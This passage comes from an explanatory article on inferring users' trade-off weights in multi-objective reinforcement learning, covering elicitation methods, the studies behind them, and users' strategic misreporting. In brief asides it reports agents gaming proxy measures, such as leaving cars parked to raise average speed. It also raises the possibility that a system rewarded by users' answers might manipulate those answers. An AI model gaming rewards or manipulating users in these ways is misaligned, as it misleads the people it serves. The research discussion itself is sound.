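Soft masking did best on the first three tasks, but its lead was large only in Four-Room. On Fruit Tree, where an agent chooses among fruits with different nutrients, every version found a solution for the first utility function and never left it. Deschamps and colleagues think consolidation scored higher there because it happened to help exploration. They also found that a standard measure of transfer to later preferences was positive for all these agents, even though they were stuck on their first solution.

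No human users took part. The agents received complete utility functions from a random generator, whereas respondents to the smart-grid questionnaire had trouble stating even one number for each value.

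## How are trade-off weights inferred from users' choices?

Respondents to the smart-grid questionnaire struggled to state thresholds, and weights are no easier to state. Someone who can't say whether comfort deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 may still know which of two evenings they would prefer. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) adds that numerical ratings vary with a person's mood, while comparisons are typically more consistent over time. The basic method is therefore to show the user two outcomes, ask which is better, and work out what the answer implies about the weights.

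Suppose the household has a linear utility with weight w on comfort. If it prefers Comfort to Mixed, then 10w > 4, so w > 0.4. If it also prefers Mixed to Green, then 4 > 10(1 − w), so w > 0.6.

### Updating a belief after one answer

People make mistakes, especially when two outcomes are almost equally good. Many methods therefore treat an answer as evidence about the weights and not as proof. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

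P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x − w·y))

Here x and y are the lists of scores, and w·x is the weighted sum for x. The chance of preferring x is the logistic function of w·x − w·y. It is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if x's sum is 1 point higher and 99% if it is 5 points higher.

The system then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible weight by the chance that a user with that weight would have given this answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the table, five weights are equally likely until the household says it prefers Comfort to Mixed.

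| Weight on comfort | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 27% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 73% | 24.4% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 95% | 31.8% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 99% | 33.2% |

The average weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Weights below 0.4 become unlikely but remain possible, so later answers can still correct a mistake.

The result depends on the scale of the scores. If they ran to 100 instead of 10, the same answer would reduce the probability of a weight of 0.3 to almost zero. The model treats answers as more reliable when the differences in score are larger, so a designer who changes the scale also changes how strongly the user's answers affect the inferred weights.

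### Choosing the next question

A question is most useful when the system cannot predict the answer. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, choose the pair of outcomes that maximises

min(average of [1 − P(x preferred to y)], average of [1 − P(y preferred to x)])

where the averages are over the current belief about the weights. The two terms always add up to 1, so the best possible value is 0.5, when the answer could equally well go either way.

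After the update above, the system predicts that the household would choose Comfort over Mixed again with a probability of 84%, Comfort over Green with 77%, and Mixed over Green with 62%. It therefore asks about Mixed and Green next.

The formula fails for a pair of identical outcomes, which scores exactly 0.5 even though the user's answer would reveal nothing about the weights. The answer to a good question must be hard to predict because the weights are uncertain, not because the user has no reason to prefer either outcome.

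### A user who has no weights

Now suppose the household prefers Mixed to both other plans. Its first answer implies a weight below 0.4 and its second a weight above 0.6, so no weight fits both. The output of the Bradley–Terry model does not show this contradiction. Starting from the same five weights, the model puts 47% of the probability on 0.5 and 22% each on 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, the most probable weight, both of the household's sincere answers count as mistakes. An agent that follows the resulting weights will run Comfort or Green but never Mixed, even though the household chose Mixed both times.

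Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* with a method called GUTS. It replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, a belief about the whole utility function. The process gives each outcome an estimated utility and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar outcomes have similar utilities. GUTS can represent a preference for Mixed, but its smoothness assumption makes it less suited to a household whose utility drops suddenly at a threshold.

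GUTS works on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns their average scores from the results. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a plausible set of average scores for the arms, and discard any arm that another dominates.
2. Draw two plausible utility functions and find the best arm under each.
3. If these are different arms, ask the user to compare them, provided that their past results differ by a statistically significant amount.
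4. Use the best arm under the first function and record the result.

As the belief becomes more precise, the two functions disagree less often and the agent asks fewer questions.

One of the tests is much like the household's problem. The best three of its five arms score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), and the simulated user's utility is 6.25 times the product of the two scores. The middle arm is worth 1 and the other two about 0.56 each, but no weighted sum ranks the middle arm first. An earlier method that assumed a weighted sum lost utility at a rate that did not fall over time. GUTS learned to choose the middle arm and did almost as well as an agent that knew the utility function from the start.

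In random problems with 20 arms and two objectives, GUTS lost only 5.8% more utility over 1,500 rounds than the fully informed agent. Less frequent answers slowed it down. With at least 20 rounds between questions, it asked 45% as many questions, and its losses after 500 rounds were 39% higher than the informed agent's. GUTS tolerated user errors of up to 10% of the best arm's utility, but at 20%, a series of wrong answers sometimes made it switch to a worse arm. The gap to the informed agent also widened with four or six objectives.

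### Ranking finished plans

If a system has already computed the Pareto front, the user can choose a plan from it without any weights, but a long list of plans is hard to search. Zintgraf and colleagues also use a Gaussian process, here to decide which plan to show next. They pick the plan with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far, which favours plans that look good or whose value is still uncertain.

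Trade-off weights can be inferred from users' answers to several kinds of question. In a pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the current favourite and a new plan. In a ranking, the user inserts the new plan into an ordered list of all the plans seen so far. In clustering, the user picks the best plan and sorts the others into groups. In a test with simulated users and five objectives, pairwise comparison gave the worst results and ranking generally the best.

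Zintgraf and colleagues also tested the methods on people. Fifty online workers chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each worker had one minute per method, which was enough for about 15 pairwise comparisons or 8 to 10 questions of the other types. All the methods led to similarly good jobs. Participants most often preferred ranking, though it took slightly more effort, and they liked clustering least. However, they answered on behalf of a character described to them, because the researchers needed a known utility function to score the results. The study therefore shows that people can apply a preference they have read about, but it doesn't show that the methods can find people's own preferences.

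Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to choose settings for the traffic lights in one of the city's busiest areas. The choice involved 11 objectives covering delays and queues. In simulations of 256 settings, 75 were not dominated by any other.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for pairwise comparison | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
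| Time for ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts spent longer on whichever method they used first, and both preferred ranking. They chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise comparison, so at least one expert's final choice depended on the method used.

A user can also choose among plans while the agent is still learning. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes an algorithm that shows the user its best policies after each round of training. The user picks one, and the algorithm then searches only for policies that improve on it. If the household picked an early plan scoring (3, 2), the search would exclude Comfort and Green, which each score 0 on one objective, but not Mixed. In tests with artificial utility functions, the method was faster than a non-interactive one when the user cared mainly about one objective. However,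 the narrower search could also trap the algorithm near a mediocre policy.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose dropping explicit questions. Their agent would start with a default policy from a trained set, watch the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, and switch policies when something seems wrong. It would need to work out which objective caused the reaction. A user who frowns on a cold evening might be unhappy about the temperature, the electricity bill or neither. Harland and colleagues present a framework without experiments, and acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after it has behaved badly.

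### How many comparisons does a linear user need?

The number of questions needed to infer a user's weights has a known bound if the user's preferences do follow a weighted sum of the objectives. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, assume that the system already has a complete model of the environment. They also assume that a user comparing two policies always picks the better one if their values differ by more than ε, and otherwise cannot tell them apart.

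A comparison shows which policy the user prefers but not by how much. Shao and colleagues address this by mixing a policy with one that does nothing. The system first asks the user to compare the best policies for each single objective and keeps the one the user prefers as a benchmark. It then runs the benchmark with some probability and otherwise does nothing, adjusting the probability until the user cannot distinguish the mixture from another policy.

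Suppose the household gives comfort a weight of 0.7 and cannot notice differences of 0.1 or less, and that doing nothing scores (0, 0). Comfort is then worth 7 and Green 3, so Comfort becomes the benchmark. The system compares Green with the following mixtures.

| Chance of running Comfort | Value of the mixture | Household's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | Mixture |
| 25% | 1.75 | Green |
| 37.5% | 2.63 | Green |
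| 43.75% | 3.06 | Cannot tell |

Green is therefore worth about 43.75% as much as Comfort, which gives a weight of 0.696 after five questions. With k objectives, the system needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons. The system uses the answers to find the relative values of several policies, then solves a set of linear equations to get the weights.

The guarantee about the final policy is weaker. Its value can fall short of the best by an amount proportional to the cube root of ε times a factor that grows with the number of objectives. Shao and colleagues do not know whether the cube root is the best possible. To halve the bound, the user would have to notice differences one-eighth the size. This would add only a few questions, but asking more questions does not help the user notice smaller differences. A wrong answer is also more damaging here than under Bayes' rule, because it sends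 the search into the wrong half of the range.

Users cannot easily judge a policy that consists of a long table of states and actions. Shao and colleagues prove that a set of at most k + 1 example runs, each with a probability, can have the same average scores as the policy. In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes with a probability of 90% and three hours with a probability of 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but someone with a plane to catch might choose the subway. The weight on time inferred from that choice would be wrong, because their model assumes that users care only about averages.

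Users often state priorities without seeing any options, as when they ask for a "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) treats such a request as a ranking of the most important objectives and shows that rankings alone cannot identify the weights. In its model, the chance of naming an objective first is proportional to e raised to the power of its weight, so adding the same amount to every weight leaves the chances unchanged. For example, a user with weights of 1 and 0 and a user with weights of 11 and 10 would both name comfort first 73% of the time, but the first would prefer the Comfort plan to one scoring (9, 3), while the second would prefer the other plan. The system therefore also needs the user's feedback on specific options.

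The timing of questions also matters. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) give an agent separate budgets for trying arms and for asking the user. An agent that planned ahead when to ask was more likely to find the best arm than one that asked at fixed intervals.

### MORAL: rewards from demonstrations, weights from questions

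All these methods start from objectives that someone has already turned into numbers. MORAL instead learns the moral rewards from demonstrations and uses questions only to set their weights.

In the first stage, one network learns to distinguish an expert's recorded behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the expert. The network's output provides a reward function for that expert. With several experts, these functions form a vector reward, to which the designer can add an ordinary task reward. In the second stage, the agent trains on the average of all weights that are still possible. It then asks which of two recent runs is better, updates the probabilities of the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, and repeats the process. Peschl and colleagues rescale each learned reward by the return of an agent that imitates the corresponding expert, so that one answer about a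 reward with large values does not rule out most of the weights.

The first test environment, Emergency, is a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward counts only time spent at the extinguisher, and the agent learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 artificial demonstrations. A simulated expert then answered 25 questions, always preferring the run that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. A large enough weight on rescues can enforce this strict priority, as in ethical embedding.

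| | MORAL | Single learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 1,000 |
| People saved, of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Firefighting score | 40.1 | 12.3 |

The method in the last column learns one reward entirely from comparisons, whereas MORAL also had the demonstrations and the task reward. The difference in the number of questions therefore exaggerates the benefit of separate rewards. MORAL had found a reasonable trade-off after 10 questions, though with less time spent on the fire.

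In the second environment, Delivery, an agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles on a larger grid. It breaks any vase it steps on. One set of demonstrations showed helping people and the other showed cleaning tiles, and both avoided vases. Each simulated user wanted a particular ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, such as 3 to 1 to 1, and preferred whichever run came closer to it. After 25 questions, most of the trained agents closely matched the requested ratio.

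These simulated users were unusual because they cared about the ratio between the three counts, not the amounts. A user who wanted equal shares would prefer a run with two deliveries, two people helped and two tiles cleaned to a run with six, five and five. The results show that a few questions can steer the balance between objectives, but these users' answers do not fit any weighted sum of the three counts.

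Peschl and colleagues also tested how much the choice of questions matters. When the questions were carefully chosen, asking more of them brought the agents closer to the requested ratios, but 50 random questions gave worse results than 25. Accuracy fell sharply when 10% of the answers were random. But even with 30% random answers, the chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions answered without errors.

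### An adversary who wants broken vases

In a further test, a simulated user tried to make the agent destructive. Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and trained the agent only on the two rewards learned from demonstrations. In all 25 answers, the user preferred the run in which the agent broke more vases. The average number of broken vases over three training runs still fell.

The result occurs because MORAL does not allow negative weights. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is 1 point under the first reward and 2 under the second. With weights w₁ and w₂, the combined penalty is w₁ + 2w₂ points. The user can reduce this penalty but never turn it into a reward. The user can choose whether an action is rewarded or penalized only when the experts disagree about it.

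Peschl and colleagues give no formal proof of this protection, and they state that it holds only if every separate reward leads to safe behaviour. The full Delivery task does not meet this condition because its delivery reward ignores vases, and the agents broke more vases as the weight on that reward increased. An adversary could therefore cause damage just by always favouring deliveries. The protection also covers only harms that the demonstrations taught the agent to avoid.

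### What the comparisons cost, and who made them

The methods need different numbers of questions partly because they leave different things for the user to settle.

| Method | Each question | Assumed utility | Questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking finished plans | Place a new plan in a list | Rises with every objective | 8 to 12 in Amsterdam | Two experts and, in a separate study, 50 online workers |
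| GUTS | Compare two arms | Smooth, rises with every objective | No fixed number, fewer over time | Simulated users |
| Mixing with "do nothing" | Compare two policies | Weighted sum | On the order of k log(k/ε) | Nobody, as the results are proofs |
| MORAL | Compare two runs | Weighted sum | 25 | Simulated users |

The Amsterdam experts needed few questions for 11 objectives, but they chose from only 75 finished settings and stopped when they were satisfied. Nobody could check whether any of the settings they never saw was better.

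### Learning the weights of a whole group

Asking every user separately is inefficient if many of them want similar things. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into groups and learn one set of weights and one policy for each group. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree on how much it matters.

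Each person answers two kinds of question about a pair of runs: which is better on each value, and which is better overall. Answers to the first kind are used to train a vector reward shared across people, and answers to the second are used to determine the weights. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the new groups, and repeats. It also collects comparisons of runs from its current policies, because a reward that fits a fixed set of old examples may be inaccurate for the behaviour it leads to.

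If the algorithm were scored only on fit, it could put every person in a separate group. Its score therefore also rewards differences in preferences between groups. Both measures come from an earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which did not cover sequential decisions.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated people with known weights in two environments. In one, firefighters balance professional procedure against saving lives at all costs. The other is the grid from the work on ethical embedding, where a car balances its own progress against safety and comfort.

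| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Different weightings among the people | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agreement with people's overall choices | 97% | 91% |
| Same, without new questions during training | 92% | 77% |
| Same, with an earlier interactive method | 92% | 89% |

The earlier method is from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proves that comparisons can lead to Pareto-optimal policies if the answers are consistent and transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). That method can call for answers based on any choice of weights, whereas the new one requires people to report only their own preferences, which is easier for a real person.

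On the car's grid, a handful of groups predicted most choices even though the people had 14 different weightings. The shared rewards were less accurate. The learned measure of comfort matched only 75% of people's answers about comfort, compared with 88% for safety. Correct weights cannot make up for that error because they would be applied to an inaccurate measure of comfort.

No real people took part in this experiment either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the overall preferences from weighted sums, the same form their algorithm fits, so the results do not show how the algorithm would handle a group who all prefer a compromise like Mixed.

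## Do elicited preferences make the objective less wrong?

Asking people about their trade-offs can correct only the errors that the questions cover. Even when they are honest, real people answer less consistently than the simulated users in most experiments, so elicitation can also add errors.

### An objective that nobody listed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an agent's reward. The person always wants more of every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

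Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values the sum of four scores, for ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, and the agent steadily shifts resources to revenue and engagement.

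| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true total peaks at 20 and ends below its starting value. Better weights on revenue and engagement would not prevent this, because any positive weights lead the agent to take everything from diversity and well-being. Equal weights already give the largest final total.

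In this example the scores cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall very far. The theorem holds for every fixed reward that keeps rising with the listed attributes, whatever algorithm the agent uses. It does not cover an agent that stops at a threshold. An agent told to stop at 5 on both revenue and engagement would end at the best total, but a designer probably wouldn't choose those levels without thinking about the other two attributes.

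Their remedy is to let the person change the reward at regular intervals. At each check, the person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource spent. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its score, which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the others. The person should therefore list revenue and engagement at first. Once all four scores reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the agent.

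This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. If the agent might ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the process can reach the best possible state if the agent can hold every unlisted attribute constant between checks, though they consider this hard in practice.

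Regular updating is a form of elicitation, but it needs an open question, such as what has got worse since the last check. The model also assumes that the person notices every change. A household that sleeps on the quiet side of the house will not report a noisy heat pump, and the neighbours who may hear it are not asked.

### A number that does not track its objective

Whether asking users for their preferences can expose a bad measure depends on what they see. In the simulated highway merge, which used average speed as a proxy for commute time, the agent raised the average by leaving some cars parked on the ramp. Users who compared only the average speeds would prefer this policy, but they would probably reject it if they watched a recording.

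The system must then be able to learn from that rejection. If it measures only average speed, it can interpret the answer only as a mistake or as a dislike of speed, and neither interpretation would lead it to measure commute time. Methods that learn the measures themselves, as MORAL does from demonstrations, are more likely to correct this error than methods that learn only weights.

### Stated importance and the range of outcomes

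Elicitation most directly targets wrong weights. Much of the evidence on how well people state weights comes from decision analysis, where people choose between options such as cars or apartments by scoring each on several objectives. Analysts often rescale the scores so that the worst option on each objective gets 0 and the best gets 10. The right weight for an objective then depends on how much the options differ on it. If all the household's plans keep the temperature within half a degree of each other, comfort should get a small weight, however much the household values comfort in general.

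Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested in two experiments whether people adjust an objective's weight when the range of available scores changes. He compared three methods of eliciting weights. In direct rating, people rate how important each objective is. In swing weighting, they judge how much it matters to move from the worst available score to the best. Trade-off weights are derived from their judgements of how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none.

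| Method | Index |
|---|---|
| Direct ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-off weights | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account when a question makes them compare values across objectives. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, supports this. Direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, another common weighting method, responded less to the range than swing and trade-off weights did. Monat reports that Weber and Borcherding, in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (1993), found too little adjustment to the range in every study they reviewed and advised analysts against methods that rely on judgements of importance.

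This evidence favours asking people to compare outcomes, as most methods for inferring weights do, over asking them to state weights. But trade-off questions have their own bias. In Fischer's experiments, they produced a higher weight for the most important objective than the other two methods did, so the weights still depended on how he asked.

Monat uses a choice between three cars to show what can happen when a buyer doesn't adjust the weights. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best on everything except price, but rescaling stretches the $200 difference in price across the whole range from 0 to 10. Monat's weights for three levels of adjustment give the following totals.

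| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Cavalier still wins narrowly in the middle row, which has the same index as Fischer's swing weights. Monat designed the example to produce this error, and he accepts that too little adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged.

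He proposes to keep people's weights and change the scale, so that the buyer decides which prices deserve a 0 and a 10 regardless of which cars are on offer. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this approach. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on people's intuitive idea of the range were no better than weights based on stated ranges.

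The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning when designers normalise each objective's reward using the best and worst results found in training. If a household says that comfort deserves 70% of the weight, that 70% means something different after every new training run. Fixed end points, such as 16 °C and 21 °C, at least keep its meaning the same from one run to the next.

### The same patients on another day

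Most surveys of moral preferences ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions, and six of these pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to notice.

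In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The two also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's more frequent choice. Someone who chose 20 answers by tossing a coin would average about 59%.

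| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 19 | 52 |
| Stability on the three easy pairs | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Stability on the three hard pairs | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. Haste does not seem to be the cause, because on the hard pair described above, people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they followed it (9.1 seconds).

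Participants changed their answers most often when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, so a system can reduce the resulting error by asking the same question more than once. But close calls are also the most informative questions, so methods that look for informative questions tend to pick them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises designers to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using these methods.

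In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions on every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. Models of an artificial participant who always followed the same list of priorities agreed on 88%, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. The remaining gap suggests that people judged the patients by somewhat different standards on different days. Asking repeatedly could then reveal a person's average standard, but it is unclear whether that average is what the person wants.

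The participants were American online workers with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey may be adequate for clear-cut or minor choices. For serious decisions, they recommend repeating the questions on different days.

### A user whose answers fit no weights

More answers reduce random error, but they do not correct a wrong formula. When the household prefers Mixed to both other plans, no weight fits its answers. The Bradley–Terry model treats the contradiction as noise and estimates a weight of 0.5, and the agent then runs one of the two plans the household rejected.

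Repeating the questions increases the model's confidence in its mistake. With five candidate weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of 0.5 rises from 47% when the household has answered each question once to 99.9% when it has given the same answer to each ten times. Yet at a weight of 0.5, the model predicts that the household will prefer Mixed only 27% of the time.

MORAL's rule for choosing questions would not help either. After the first two answers, it would ask the household to compare Comfort with Green, because that result is the hardest to predict, at even odds. The answer would reveal nothing about Mixed. A search for circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) would also miss the problem, because the household ranks Mixed first and its preferences contain no circle.

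A system could detect the error by comparing the model's predictions with repeated answers. If the household chooses Mixed over Comfort ten times out of ten, the model with a weight of 0.5 gives this result a probability of about two in a million. Such consistency is also evidence against random answering, which a system that estimates how noisy the user is could otherwise use to explain the preference for Mixed. The system should repeat the questions on different days and in a different order, as in the kidney studies, because people might otherwise answer from memory.

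Another way is to test a rival formula. Suppose the system also considers the square root of the product of the two scores, which gives Mixed 4 and the other plans 0. With this formula, the Bradley–Terry model gives each of the household's answers a probability of 98%. Together, the first two answers are about 31 times as probable as they are with a weighted sum, averaged over the five candidate weights. Two careless answers could produce the same evidence, so the system should test both formulas on new questions. If there is no particular rival to test, the system could use a flexible model such as the Gaussian process in GUTS.

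The system could also show the household its intended plan alongside the plans the household preferred earlier. This needs no statistics and would expose the error as soon as the household saw Comfort beside Mixed.

These checks matter more if preferences like the household's are common. In the summary of his doctoral thesis, Deschamps argues that non-linear utility functions reflect real users' preferences better than weighted sums but are considerably harder to handle. The checks can detect a wrong formula, but they don't close the gap between what people choose and what they truly prefer. Deschamps and colleagues warn that this gap may become the main limit on users' satisfaction as learning algorithms improve.

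### Are thresholds easier to state than weights?

A threshold has an advantage because it concerns one objective in its own units. "At least 19 °C" means the same thing whatever the other options are, so the range of outcomes should affect a threshold less than it affects a weight.

Errors in a threshold can also do less harm than errors in a weight. For the house controller with a dial instead of three plans, a weight of 0.6 on comfort gives a comfort score of 7.5. If the household says 0.65 by mistake, comfort rises to 9.3. If it instead means to set a minimum comfort score of 7.5 but overstates it by the same 5% of the scale, comfort rises only to 8. With the three fixed plans, any pair of thresholds above 0 and up to 4 selects Mixed, so errors within that range don't change the plan.

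But Fischer found that people judged weights better when the question made them compare objectives. A question about a threshold doesn't do that, so someone can ask for 80% on every objective without considering whether any plan could achieve it. This may have happened in the smart-grid experiment with one user, where every situation was a dilemma.

Respondents to the smart-grid questionnaire struggled to set thresholds, but neither it nor the kidney studies tested whether people would state the same threshold twice. Asking the same people for thresholds and weights in repeated sessions would show which they state more consistently. Consistency would not be enough, though, because someone could state the same unrealistic threshold every time.

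### Engineers who tune rewards by hand

Elicitation need not be perfect to be worthwhile, since the usual alternative is for engineers to design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they designed a reward for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and assign a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

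Although all participants knew the goal, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

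Most of them decided how good each combination was and assigned the numbers accordingly. One participant chose these rewards:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hungry** | 1 | −0.35 |
| **Hungry** | 0.3 | −1 |

The best policy for this reward is to drink forever. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 at almost every step, while a trip to the food risks thirst and its penalties. Being hungry but not thirsty does seem better than being both, but the participant judged each moment separately, and the agent adds up the rewards over time.

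Elicitation can go wrong in the same way. A user who rates single moments may rank them sensibly and still produce a bad reward. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts training an agent were similarly short-sighted. Comparing whole runs is safer because the user judges the result of all the steps together.

Hand-tuned rewards also tend to suit one training set-up. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that performed much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed the task after training with them. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at 0.8. A household's preference between two evenings does not depend on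 the discount factor, so elicited trade-offs could be easier to carry over to a new algorithm, though the reward built from them may still need tuning.

The error rates in the two sets of studies are not comparable because Booth and colleagues' participants knew the goal and had trouble expressing it as a reward, while Boerstler and colleagues' participants had trouble deciding what they wanted. An engineer who sets the weights for someone else's house has to express the goal as a reward and also guess what the household wants. Elicitation helps with the guess, but someone still has to turn the answers into a reward that works.

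Neither study compared elicited trade-offs with hand-set ones. A direct test would give an engineer and an elicitation system the same list of objectives and train one controller on the trade-offs from each. Households would live with both controllers for several weeks without knowing which was which, then choose one to keep. They would not have to state a weight or a threshold, and they could reject either controller for a fault that neither list of questions had covered, such as heat pump noise.

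## Can elicitation be gamed?

Unstable answers can still be honest, but users who share a system may get a better result by exaggerating their preferences. A system rewarded according to its users' answers may get more reward by changing those answers. It may also raise the score that represents a moral value without advancing that value.

### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose three people share the house, and their ideal weights on comfort are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The controller uses the mean of their reports, which is 0.47 if everyone is honest. If the third resident reports 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.57, which is closer to that resident's ideal. This false report raises comfort from 4.4 to 6.5 in the version of the house with a dial, and switches the plan from Green to Comfort in the version with three fixed plans.

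The first resident can retaliate by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 0.5. Neither can then gain by changing their report, but the controller no longer has any record of what they want.

The median, or middle report, is 0.5 when everyone is honest. It stays at 0.5 if the third resident reports 1.0 or anything else above 0.5. A report below 0.5 would lower the median, away from the third resident's ideal. The first resident can only raise the median, which also moves it away from their ideal, and the second already has their ideal weight. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

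The argument for the median requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal weight and, on either side of it, likes a weight less the further away it is. Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which rules are strategyproof under this condition, and the median is one of them. In the house with the dial, residents with weighted-sum preferences meet the condition, but a resident who hates a lukewarm house might not. If the third resident likes 0.7 best, 0.2 second and 0.5 least, reporting 0.7 honestly leaves the median at 0.5, while reporting 0.2 moves it to 0.2.

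The residents could also vote on plans instead of weights. If their preferences are single-peaked over the order Green, Mixed, Comfort, nobody ranks Mixed last. If each plan is one resident's favourite, the median favourite is Mixed, which no weight can select.

When people may rank the options in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits which rules can be strategyproof. If a rule always picks a definite winner and can select at least three different options, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. The household's three plans are enough for the theorem to apply.

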